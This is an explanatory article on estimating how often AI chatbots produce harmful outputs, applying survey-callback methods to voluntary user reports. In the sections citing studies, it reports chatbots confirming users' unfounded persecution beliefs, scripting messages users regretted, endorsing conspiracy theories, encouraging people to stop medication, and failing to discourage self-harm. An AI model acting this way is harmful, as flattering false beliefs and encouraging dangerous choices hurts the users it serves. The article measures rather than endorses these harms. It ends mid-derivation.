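# Estimating how often AI systems produce harmful outputs from voluntary user reports and repeated contact

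## Why a count of user reports does not give a rate of harm

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are harmful, of its conversations that contain a harmful output, or of its users who receive one. Providers need this rate to tell whether a new model is safer than the old one, and regulators need it to tell rare faults from common ones. But much of the evidence comes from voluntary reports. Chatbots often have a thumbs-down or "report" button, and some organisations outside the industry run their own reporting forms. Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026), for instance, is an online form for Australians who have experienced harm from any kind of AI. Researchers use similar accounts in studies such as *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which covers 185 reports, some of them second-hand.

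Reports like these can establish that a harm happens, and often how it happens. Its frequency is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and did not report it. Survey statisticians face the same problem with people who do not answer questionnaires. They have found that a record of repeated attempts to reach those people can make up for the missing answers, under an assumption that they must defend case by case. An AI provider can also contact its users repeatedly, so the method might work for user reports too.

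### The parts of a harm rate

Before anyone counts, they have to settle what counts as harmful, what the unit is, and which population and period the rate covers.

Definitions of harm vary a good deal. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They note that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user checks with a pharmacist first, the conversation is included in a tally of harmful outputs and in the harm rate as defined above, but not in a tally of injuries.

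A harm rate can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on whether it is calculated per output, per conversation or per user. Suppose 2,000 people hold 10,000 conversations of ten outputs each, and 500 of the conversations contain exactly one harmful output. The harm rate is 5% of conversations but only 0.5% of outputs. If those 500 conversations belong to 400 different people, 20% of users received at least one harmful output.

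Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a template for specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. They apply it to conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so by their figures the harm rate fell from roughly 60% to 33% while the number of harmful conversations rose. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots. A news-based incident database that they searched held one distinct individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, after they removed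 duplicates and composite stories. News coverage favours actual injuries and deaths, which explains part of the gap, but no adjustment to the database counts would produce an estimate in the millions.

### Three hundred reports

A hypothetical chatbot holds 10,000 conversations in one week, each with a different user. Its provider receives 300 reports of harmful outputs, each about a different conversation.

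Let Y = 1 if a conversation contained a harmful output and Y = 0 if it did not. Let R = 1 if the user answered, which with a report button means clicking it, and R = 0 if the user stayed silent. X stands for whatever the provider knows about every conversation, reported or not, such as its topic or the model version. The harm rate is P(Y = 1), the probability that a conversation picked at random was harmful. If every report is correct, then

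P(R = 1) = P(Y = 1) × P(R = 1 | Y = 1),

where the last term is the chance that a user reports, given that harm occurred. The left side is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. Both factors on the right are unknown. If 60% of harmed users report, the 300 reports come from 500 harmful conversations. If 10% do, they come from 3,000.

| Share of harmed users who report | Harmful conversations | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
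| 100% | 300 | 3% |
| 60% | 500 | 5% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30% |
| 3% | 10,000 | 100% |

Every row fits the 300 reports exactly. More data of the same kind would not narrow down the harm rate, because a provider with ten million conversations and 300,000 reports would have the same column of possible rates. Statisticians would say that reports from a button do not identify the harm rate, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave more than one possible value for it.

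Even the 3% floor assumes that nobody reports a harmless conversation. Suppose 60% of harmed users and 1% of unharmed users file reports. Then 339 harmful conversations would produce the 300 reports, about 203 correct and 97 mistaken, and the harm rate would be 3.4%.

Watching the count over time doesn't help much either. A rise from 300 reports to 450 could mean that harmful conversations became 50% more common, that the provider made the button easier to find, or that the chatbot's conversations rose to 15,000 that week. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about incident databases, where a raw count depends on how likely people are to report, how much the system is used and how much harm each use causes. They prefer to compare two periods because reporting bias cancels out if it is stable. However, the comparison doesn't show the level of harm in either period.

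### Missing at random and nonignorable nonresponse

A report button collects responses only from users who say they received a harmful output. Suppose instead that the provider asks all 10,000 users whether the chatbot gave them a harmful output, yes or no. R = 1 now means that the user gave either answer. Suppose also that 300 of the 2,000 conversations about health and 200 of the other 8,000 were harmful, for a true total of 500.

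In the easy case, 40% of health users answer and 10% of the others do, and harm makes no difference to either figure. The provider gets 800 answers from each group, with 120 yeses from the health users and 20 from the rest. Taken together that is 140 out of 1,600, or 8.75%, which is too high because health users answered more. But the provider knows the topic of every conversation and can weight the groups back to their true sizes: 15% × 0.2 + 2.5% × 0.8 = 5%, the right answer. Here the missing answers are *missing at random*. Whether an answer is missing does not depend on the answer itself, once the provider takes X into account:

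P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X).

The name misleads slightly, since health users and other users plainly do not go missing at the same rate.

Now suppose that harm affects whether users answer. On every topic, 60% of harmed users answer and 20% of unharmed users do. The provider receives 300 yeses and 1,900 noes, a raw share of 13.6%. Weighting by topic lowers this only to 12.6%, still two and a half times the true rate, because harmed users are over-represented among those who answered within each topic. This is called *nonignorable nonresponse*, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after the provider has taken X into account. The provider can't detect this from the answers, because the same 300 yeses and 1,900 noes would arise if 3,000 conversations were harmful and 10% of harmed users and about 27% of unharmed users answered.

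People who answer a survey can differ from those who do not. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, studied a postal survey that followed the 2020 US presidential election. Among people who answered the first invitation, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only after the second. Official turnout implies that 42.4% of those who never answered had voted. With chat products, even the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Unhappy users may be more likely to complain, but in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a model estimated from transcripts that satisfaction averaged 3.62 among customers who returned a rating and 2.91 among those who did not.

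Correcting for nonignorable nonresponse requires further assumptions or information beyond the answers themselves. *Semiparametric inference for inequality measures under nonignorable nonresponse using callback data* (2026) gets this information from callbacks in income surveys, where rich households often respond less. A callback is a further recorded attempt to get an answer from someone who has not yet given one, made whether or not that person was harmed. If harm affects willingness to answer equally at the first two attempts, differences between people who answer early and those who answer late provide information about the people who never answer.

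### What researchers have proposed for AI

Work on user reports about AI has mostly concerned how to gather them and make them count for something. The fullest proposal is by Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a position paper that appears in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should Be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. An aggregated individual reporting mechanism, in their sense, has three components:

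- People affected by a particular AI system submit reports about specific experiences with it.
- An administrator aggregates the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
- Certain results lead the administrator to act, for instance by withdrawing a model version.

The administrator can be the provider, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System already works this way. Dai and colleagues know of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news events about any AI system, and the Australian register is similarly open-ended. This makes it hard to calculate a rate, because there is no defined population to divide by.

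They argue for such mechanisms mainly as a way to discover problems, and they accept that social media posts cannot support claims about absolute prevalence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That problem was clear without a harm rate, but the rate matters more for less obvious problems.

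They list three ways for an administrator to handle reporting behaviour. The administrator can take the reports as they come, make assumptions (for example, that reporting rates do not vary too wildly between groups), or look for side information, for example by verifying some of the reports. Verification is worth doing, but in the invented example it would only separate the correct reports from the mistaken ones among the 300. It would give no information about the 9,700 users who did not report. Callbacks are also side information, and they are aimed at those users.

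#### Assuming a limit on how reporting varies

An earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), relies on assumptions alone to look for groups that suffer more harm than average. It assumes that an administrator knows the make-up of the whole population and compares each group's share of the reports with its share of that population. In the invented example, health conversations are 20% of the total but account for 180 of the 300 reports, or 60%, so they are over-represented by a factor of 3.

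That could reflect more harm or merely more reporting. To separate the two, the method uses the report-to-incidence ratio, P(R = 1) / P(Y = 1), which is the number of reports per harmful event. The administrator assumes that no group's ratio exceeds the overall ratio by more than a factor b. A group's harm rate equals its reporting rate divided by its ratio, so it follows that

group's harm rate / average harm rate ≥ over-representation / b.

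In the paper's illustration, b is 1.25 and a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, so its members experience harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. For the invented health conversations, the bound is 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. This bound holds in every row of the table except the last, where every conversation is harmful. The assumed limit rules out that row, because no group could then be harmed more often than average. If there were 500 harmful conversations in all, at least 12% of health conversations were harmful, and if there were 3,000, at least 72% were. Groups can therefore be compared without knowing the overall rate, but the comparison does little to help estimate that rate.

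The paper also gives a formula for a group's absolute harm rate. The formula uses how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report, relative to the average person, and Dai and colleagues say that these relative rates cannot be estimated directly from reports. For example, suppose all the invented chatbot's users form one group, with an average reporting rate of 3% and no mistaken reports. If harmed users report 60% of the time, which is 20 times the average, the formula gives a harm rate of 1/20, or 5%. If they report 10% of the time, it gives 30%.

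The method detected unequal harm well in vaccine data. In a replay of US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports. A second trial, which used US mortgage applications from 2019 with simulated reporting, gives some idea of what happens when the assumed limit is wrong. The largest b allowed for was 1.5, but in two of the three reporting patterns the most report-prone group's ratio was 2.3 and 2.7 times the average, which nobody would know outside a simulation. The groups flagged first were still mostly worse off, with average harm between 1.47 and 1.98 times the population's. In one setting, where applicants in worse financial health reported more, the figure was 1.05, against a target of 1.2.

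A separate 2025 workshop abstract, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation: Mechanism Design & Modeling Considerations*, sketches models of how users interact with a reporting mechanism. It leaves open how to reward people so that they send good reports, and how to draw reliable conclusions from reports that are not a random sample.

#### Assuming typical click rates

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) comes closest to correcting the overall rate. It uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to estimate how often a language model's responses are satisfactory, rather than how often they are harmful. Within each topic, the provider sees only two numbers, the count of clicks and the share that are positive, but has to estimate three: the true quality, the click rate of satisfied users and the click rate of dissatisfied users.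 The yes-or-no survey of the invented chatbot has the same problem, since it too gives only two numbers, 300 yeses and 1,900 noes.

They close the gap with priors, which are ranges of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. They assume that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often. They tested this on a public set of graded responses with simulated clicks. The true share of good responses was 62.5%. The raw clicks gave 26.2%, and the corrected estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. Versions of the model without informative priors were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

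The improvement is large, but the 7% in the prior exactly matched the average click rate of the simulated satisfied users, whose rates were spread evenly between 2% and 12%. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users whose satisfaction did not affect their clicking, the raw figure was off by 2.5 points and the corrected one by 12.5. The correction is only as accurate as the provider's existing beliefs about its users' habits. Callbacks would replace some of those beliefs with data, but they require their own assumption. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied them to reports of AI harm.

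## How harm changes the chance that a user reports

Harm can raise or lower the chance that a user complains, depending on the kind of harm. In the survey example, harmed users were three times as likely to answer as unharmed users, but real users may not behave like that. An invented citation annoys the user who discovers it, and giving a thumbs-down takes a second. But when a chatbot agrees with a user's unfounded suspicions about a neighbour, the user welcomes the answer and may give it a thumbs-up or no rating at all.

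### Harmful conversations that users rated highly

The best evidence comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with it between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterwards, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect. It comes in three types:

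- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms a false or unfounded belief, for instance that relatives and intelligence agencies are conspiring against the user.
- Value judgment distortion: the user leaves a moral judgment to the chatbot, for instance whether a partner is "toxic", and accepts the verdict.
- Action distortion: the user leaves a personal decision or message to the chatbot, for instance by sending a breakup text exactly as Claude wrote it.

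Language models classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little bearing on the subject, such as plain coding help, or in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type. For example, letting a wrong statistic pass counts as mild reality distortion, and confirming a government plot counts as severe. When Opus rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues call these cases *actualized*.

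Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. At those rates, the invented week of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight with severe potential for reality distortion. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

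These rates are less certain than the sample size suggests. One person labelled 50 conversations as a check, and Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough for comparing topics. But the severe reality distortion cases are only about 1% of the conversations that passed the first filter, so Opus could have produced all of them by wrongly rating 1% of those conversations as severe, and 50 conversations are too few to rule this out. The filter also lowers the rates, since in a test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one type.

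Sharma and colleagues used a different sample to find out what users thought of such conversations. Claude's users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers sampled 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with nearly the same number from every month except the last. They classified them in the same way. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The table compares the disempowering conversations with that average.

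| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Actualized | Thumbs-up share, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share, actualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

(The two columns of rates come from the December sample and the two columns of ratings from the rated one. Actualized cases can outnumber severe ones because some began as moderate.)

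Users liked all three types of conversation before acting on them. After they acted, the thumbs-up share was much lower than average for every type except reality distortion. Typically, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, regretted it, and returned to the conversation to say so. In the reality distortion cases, some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of a false belief, but most still held the belief and kept rating the conversations favourably. The result for actualized value judgments deserves little weight because the researchers had found no genuine example on which to test that part of the classifier.

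Timing may explain part of the higher approval. The thumbs-up share for all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common among them over the same period. The flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users rated everything more favourably. Their approval rate would exceed the 79.8% average even if users liked them no better than other conversations from the same month. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, but their comparison pools the months. Timing is a less likely explanation for the low ratings of actualized action distortion, since ratings were generally rising.

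### Whether harmed users rate at all

A thumbs-up share describes only the people who clicked. The number of complaints also depends on how many harmed users click anything:

P(thumbs-down | harm) = P(any rating | harm) × P(thumbs-down | any rating, harm).

High approval makes the last factor small. The study's figures suggest, however, that the factor before it may be large. When the researchers tried their first filter on 5,000 rated conversations, it kept 21.6% of them, whereas it kept 7.35% of ordinary conversations. By Bayes' rule,

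P(rated | kept) / P(rated) = P(kept | rated) / P(kept) = 21.6 / 7.35 ≈ 2.9.

So users were roughly three times as likely to rate the personal and emotional conversations that the filter looks for as to rate an average conversation. Mild reality distortion was also about three times as common in rated conversations as in ordinary ones. It appeared in about 1 in 20 rated conversations in November 2025 and about 1 in 60 ordinary conversations that December.

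Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing rates in the two samples directly, because people choose whether to rate. The comparison here is meant to measure that choice. But the samples also cover different dates, and the filter selects sensitive subjects as well as harmful answers, so the factor of three is only a rough indication.

Even so, it could reverse the apparent lesson of the thumbs-up figures, because users could approve of disempowering conversations at a higher rate and still complain about them more often. Suppose that 20% of all ratings are thumbs-down, compared with 15% of the ratings of disempowering conversations, and that users rate disempowering conversations three times as often as the average conversation. Disempowering conversations would then get 3 × 15 / 20 = 2.25 times as many thumbs-downs per conversation as the average.

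None of this measures how often people click in absolute terms. Sharma and colleagues drew a nearly fixed number of rated conversations each month, so their sample size doesn't reflect how many users rate. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 400 who answered about their use of the thumbs buttons, 53% said they clicked at least half the times they used ChatGPT. This figure is of little use as a general rate because the researchers sought people who had given feedback and relied on what respondents remembered. A provider can easily calculate its own rate by dividing the ratings in its logs by the number of conversations, but outsiders depend on the provider to publish it.

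### Four steps between a harm and a report

Even a user who has clearly been harmed has to notice the harm, blame the chatbot for it, find a way to report it and choose to do so. The chance of a report is the product of four probabilities:

P(report | harm) = P(notices) × P(blames the chatbot) × P(finds a way) × P(chooses to report),

where each probability applies only to users who have got through the previous step. Of the 500 harmed users in the invented example, suppose that 400 notice, 360 of them blame the chatbot, 330 of those find the report button and 300 click it. The overall chance is 60%, as before.

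#### Noticing the harm

Reality distortion is an obvious example of a harm its victim cannot see. In the conversations about persecution, users told Claude about ordinary events such as technical glitches, Claude emphatically confirmed their belief, and they treated that as further proof. They seldom tested the belief against anything else. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential where users were in distress, were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. The people at most risk may therefore also be the least likely to notice, since someone who trusts a chatbot's judgment over their own has little reason to suspect its answers.

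Other harms become apparent only after the conversation, so researchers may also miss them in the logs. The actualized cases include only users who came back and wrote something that revealed the harm. A person who sent the message, regretted it and never reopened the conversation would not be counted, so Sharma and colleagues consider their actualized rates probable lower bounds.

#### Blaming the chatbot

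Among users who regretted sending messages Claude wrote, some blamed Claude and others blamed themselves. The researchers paraphrase one user as saying "you made me do stupid things" and another as saying "I should have listened to my own intuition". The second user may see what happened as a personal failing rather than something to report. This seems especially likely with advice, because the user made the final decision, whereas a user who is given an invented reference can blame only the chatbot.

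#### Finding a way to report

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 78 people in their survey who had not given feedback through ChatGPT's interface why. The most common reason, given by 27, was that they did not know they could. Of the people who had used at least one of the feedback features, 95% found it easy. The main obstacle, at least in 2023, was that people did not know about the feature, and a provider could reduce it by making the button more prominent.

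ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, so the feedback can miss harms that take time to appear. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a well-written message on Monday and loses a friend over it on Tuesday, the provider's data will still show a favourable rating.

About a fifth of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had shared feedback about ChatGPT outside its interface, most often on X. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025, keeping 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. A provider that counts only clicks on its own button misses complaints made elsewhere, but adding them would risk double-counting, since the same person may complain in both places.

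#### Choosing to report

People who know about the button will use it only if they think the problem is worth reporting. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it asked for feedback on harmful outputs in particular. But among the 152 survey respondents who had written comments in the feedback box, social or ethical concerns were the least common listed motive. They more often wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the system or report a technical fault. Only 11% had heard back from OpenAI, which gives users little reason to make the effort again.

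The Reddit discussions show a similar tendency. Li, Ma and colleagues used a language model to sort the complaints into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The most frequent category was validity and reliability, which covers outputs that are wrong or do not do the job. Users associated ChatGPT more with safety and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy and Claude with security. These differences are not a sound basis for ranking the products, because they could come from the chatbots themselves or from the people who discuss them. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, so a complaint that many readers enjoyed or shared was more likely to be included.

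Severity can prompt people to report a problem. City residents, for example, report hazardous street problems faster than harmless ones. Embarrassment could discourage reporting. Clicking one of Claude's thumbs buttons shares the full conversation with Anthropic, and a user who has been writing about an affair or self-harm may prefer not to share it, even anonymously. If the rough factor of three is right, personal conversations as a whole still attract more ratings than others, but embarrassment could suppress reports about the most sensitive ones.

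### Why a fixed multiplier fails

A provider might try to avoid these problems by measuring the reporting rate once. Suppose experts check a random sample of the 10,000 invented conversations and correctly estimate that 500 of them were harmful. The provider received 300 reports, so it decides to multiply all future report counts by 500/300, or 5/3.

This works only while the chance that a harmed user reports stays at 60%. Suppose that the 500 harmful conversations all contained obvious errors, which 80% of users notice, and that 75% of those who notice report them. Then the chatbot also starts telling users pleasant falsehoods, which only 20% notice. If 75% of those who notice still report, users report 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of the falsehoods.

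| Week | Obvious errors | Pleasant falsehoods | All harmful conversations | Reports | Provider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 0 | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Second | 400 | 400 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| Third | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 210 | 350 |

Between the first week and the third, the harm rate rises from 5% to 11%, while the provider's estimate falls from 5% to 3.5%. Users still report each kind of harm at the same rate, but the mix of harms has changed.

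This kind of shift may have affected the Claude data. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. One possible explanation they give is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users send less feedback about such mistakes and disempowering conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. This could happen even if the true rate stayed the same.

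Separate multipliers for obvious errors and pleasant falsehoods would correct the estimate in the invented example, but only because its reporting rates never change. Those rates would change if the reporting button became more prominent, a new group of users joined, or the chatbot got better at sounding right. An estimator therefore has to allow harmed users to be either more or less likely to respond than unharmed users, and it has to estimate the difference from data collected in the same period as the reports.

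Repeated contact can supply such data for the last two steps, because users don't have to find a button and the provider can ask again if they stay silent. It helps much less with the first two steps, because a user who believes a pleasant falsehood will say that nothing harmful happened, however many times the provider asks. Correcting these mistaken answers requires a sample of conversations judged by someone other than the user.

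## How repeated contact makes the rate recoverable

In the hypothetical yes-or-no survey of 10,000 users, 300 answered yes and 1,900 answered no. Suppose the provider asks the other 7,800 the same question a few days later. This time 80 answer yes and 760 answer no. The remaining 6,960 never answer.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in round one | 300 | 1,900 | 2,200 |
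| Answered in round two | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| Never answered | ? | ? | 6,960 |

Yeses made up 13.6% of the answers in round one and 9.5% in round two. If harm had not affected who answered in either round, the two shares would differ only by chance. The provider therefore has evidence of nonignorable nonresponse, which it could not get from one round. But to calculate the harm rate, it still has to fill in the bottom row, a problem survey statisticians have worked on since the 1940s.

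### From home visits to statistical models

Houseman's *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem* describes an early solution, proposed by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz in 1946. They would mail a questionnaire to everyone, draw a random sample of the people who did not return it, and make every effort to interview everyone in that sample in person. In the invented survey, a random 780 of the 7,800 nonrespondents would include about 20 harmed users. That scales up to about 200, and adding the 300 harmed users from round one gives the true rate of 5%.

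This method does not require a theory of why people stay silent, but it works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers. Kim and Im (2014) point out in *Propensity score adjustment with several follow-ups* that some people don't answer follow-ups either. Only 11% of the 7,800 invented users answered the second request.

Alfred Politz and Willard Simmons tried in 1949 to avoid return visits. In their plan, as Houseman describes it, an interviewer visits each home once and asks the person there whether they were in at six random times, one of which is the time of the interview. Someone who was in at two of the six times would be home for about a third of visits, so their answers count three times to make up for similar people who were out.

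Dividing each answer by the probability of getting it removes the bias, as long as the probabilities are correct and none of them is zero. Later methods still use this weighting. But Politz and Simmons could estimate only how often people were at home, and a chatbot user who ignores a survey question is more like someone who is at home but doesn't answer the door.

#### Letting late answers stand in for missing ones

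Another approach uses the people who answer late. In 1949 Walter Hendricks proposed measuring people's resistance to returning a mailed questionnaire by which mailing they answered. Those who replied to the first mailing had one unit of resistance, those who replied to the second had two, and so on. He assumed that resistance followed a particular distribution, estimated its average across the whole mailing list, and used the survey answer corresponding to that average as his estimate for the list.

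The later, simpler *continuum of resistance* assumes that people who never answer resemble those who answered last. For instance, *Assessment of Non-Response Bias in Estimates of Alcohol Consumption*, based on a survey in England, used participants who needed seven or more contact attempts to represent people who did not take part.

In the invented survey, 9.5% of the last people to answer were harmed. If the same were true of the 6,960 who never answered, about 663 of them would have been harmed. Adding the 380 who reported harm gives 1,043, or 10.4% of all users. This estimate is better than the 12.5% rate among all respondents, but still twice the true rate.

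The estimate is too high because it assumes that the people who answered in round two have the same harm rate as the people who never answered. Both groups come from the same 7,800, so their rates can match only if harm had no effect on who answered the second request. The calculation therefore allows harm to affect who answers in round one but not in round two, which is hard to believe when the question and the users are the same.

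Evidence against this assumption appeared soon after the idea itself. Houseman cites examples that Robert Ford and Hans Zeisel published in 1949, in which early and late replies were about the same but people who never replied differed substantially. In the 2020 turnout survey, people who answered only the second invitation had voted at almost twice the rate of those who never answered.

#### Modelling each attempt

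In *Adjusting for nonresponse bias using logistic regression* (1990), Alho modelled the chance of an answer at each attempt. The model uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 60% chance of answering means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Among people who have not yet answered,

log(odds of answering in round k) = αₖ + βX + γY.

Here αₖ is the general willingness to answer in round k, which can fall if people are less likely to answer a second request. X stands for known characteristics, such as the topic of the conversation, and β is their effect. γ is the effect of harm, and exp(γ) is the response odds ratio, the odds that a harmed person answers divided by the odds that an unharmed person answers. If γ is zero, the answers are missing at random. Alho's model gives β and γ the same values in every round. After estimating the parameters, the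 provider can calculate each respondent's chance of answering and weight the answers as Politz and Simmons did.

Researchers have since applied this kind of model to online programmes, where many participants drop out of contact. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* explains how to use it in a trial of an internet programme about alcohol. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* fits a version of it to data from an online trial for people giving up smoking, in which staff phoned each participant up to ten times and then sent an email.

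Kim and Im developed an estimation method for several follow-ups when the last is also incomplete, and used it on a Korean employment survey. Qin and Follmann (2014), in *Semiparametric maximum likelihood inference by using failed contact attempts*, avoided assuming any particular distribution for the answers, but they still needed a common γ. In slides for a talk, Qin and Follmann (2015) list possible ways to relax this requirement and ask for suggestions.

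The model in *Semiparametric maximum likelihood inference for nonignorable nonresponse with callbacks* (Guan, Leung and Qin, 2018) requires equal effects only in the first two rounds. But the proof that the model is identified covers only continuous quantities, such as health spending, and not a yes-or-no question about harm.

Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, showed that the logistic formula was unnecessary. Their method requires the answer to have the same effect on response in the first two rounds, but that effect can take any mathematical form, and the answer can be a number, a category or a yes or no. Known characteristics can have different effects in different rounds. *A semiparametric two-sample homogeneity test with nonignorable nonresponse using callback data* (2026), which tests whether two populations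 have the same distribution of answers, still uses a stricter version that assumes a common γ across all attempts within each population.

### Why a second round is not enough by itself

The two rounds give the provider four numbers: 300, 1,900, 80 and 760. The 6,960 adds nothing, because it is what remains of the 10,000. Miao and colleagues point out that these four numbers depend on five unknowns:

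- the harm rate;
- the chance that a harmed person answers in round one;
- the chance that an unharmed person answers in round one;
- the chance that a harmed person answers in round two, having not answered in round one;
- the same chance for an unharmed person.

Further rounds would still leave the provider with one more unknown than it has numbers, because each round adds two of both. After ten rounds, it would have 20 numbers and 21 unknowns.

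Without any assumption, the total number of harmed users could be anywhere from 380, if none of the 6,960 was harmed, to 7,340, if all of them were. After round one alone, the range was 300 to 8,100, so the second round narrowed it only slightly.

Each possible total of harmed users implies different response rates. If 1,000 users were harmed, for example, then 700 harmed users and 7,100 unharmed users did not answer in round one. Of these, 80 harmed users and 760 unharmed users answered in round two. The table gives the implied response odds ratio in each round for four possible totals.

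| Harmed users | Harm rate | Response odds ratio, round one | Response odds ratio, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 12.2 | 36.5 |
| 500 | 5% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.17 |

All four rows fit the survey results exactly. To choose between them, the provider needs one more equation.

### The missing equation

Miao and colleagues assume *stableness of resistance*, meaning that the response odds ratio is the same in the first and second rounds. Of the four rows, only the one with 500 harmed users satisfies this assumption. The assumption removes one unknown, because once the provider knows both groups' odds of answering in round one and the unharmed group's odds in round two, it can calculate the harmed group's odds in round two.

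The assumption allows people to be much less willing to answer a second request than a first, provided that the odds fall by the same factor in both groups. In the invented survey, harmed users' odds of answering fall from 1.5 to 0.67 and unharmed users' odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, both by a factor of 2.25. The ratio of harmed users' odds to unharmed users' odds can be above or below 1, so the provider doesn't have to know in advance whether harm encourages or discourages people from answering. This ratio can also vary by topic, as long as it is stable within each one. For example, harm could strongly affect response after conversations about health and have no effect after conversations about software.

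The assumption has to hold for only two rounds. If the provider makes a third or fourth attempt, harm can affect who answers then in any way. Li and colleagues, who adapted the method for their turnout study, show that any two consecutive rounds are enough. If the ratio is stable between rounds two and three, for example, the provider can treat everyone who did not answer in round one as a separate survey population, estimate its harm rate from those two rounds, and then add back the people who answered in round one.

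A second condition, *positivity*, requires that in each round both harmed and unharmed people have some chance of answering and some chance of not answering. If everyone who received a harmful output deleted their account before the survey went out, the provider would receive no yeses in either round and could not distinguish this from a chatbot that had harmed nobody. If a few harmed people answered in round one but none did in round two, the method would still have nothing to compare the first-round answers with.

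### Solving for the harm rate

For a yes-or-no question, the calculation needs only simple algebra. Let y be 1 for harmed people and 0 for unharmed people, and define three numbers for each group:

- a(y) is the number who answer in round one;
- b(y) is the number who answer in round two;
- m(y) is the number who do not answer in round one, which the provider does not know.

The odds of answering in round one are a(y)/m(y), the number who answered divided by the number who did not. In round two, b(y) of those m(y) people answered and m(y) − b(y) did not, so the odds are b(y)/(m(y) − b(y)).

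Let d be the first-round odds divided by the second-round odds. Stableness of resistance means that d is the same for both groups, because two groups whose odds fall by the same factor keep the same ratio to each other. Dividing one expression by the other gives

d = a(y)/m(y) × (m(y) − b(y))/b(y) = a(y)/b(y) − a(y)/m(y).

The last term is the first-round odds. Rearranging,

first-round odds = a(y)/b(y) − d,

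and therefore

m(y) = a(y) / (a(y)/b(y) − d).

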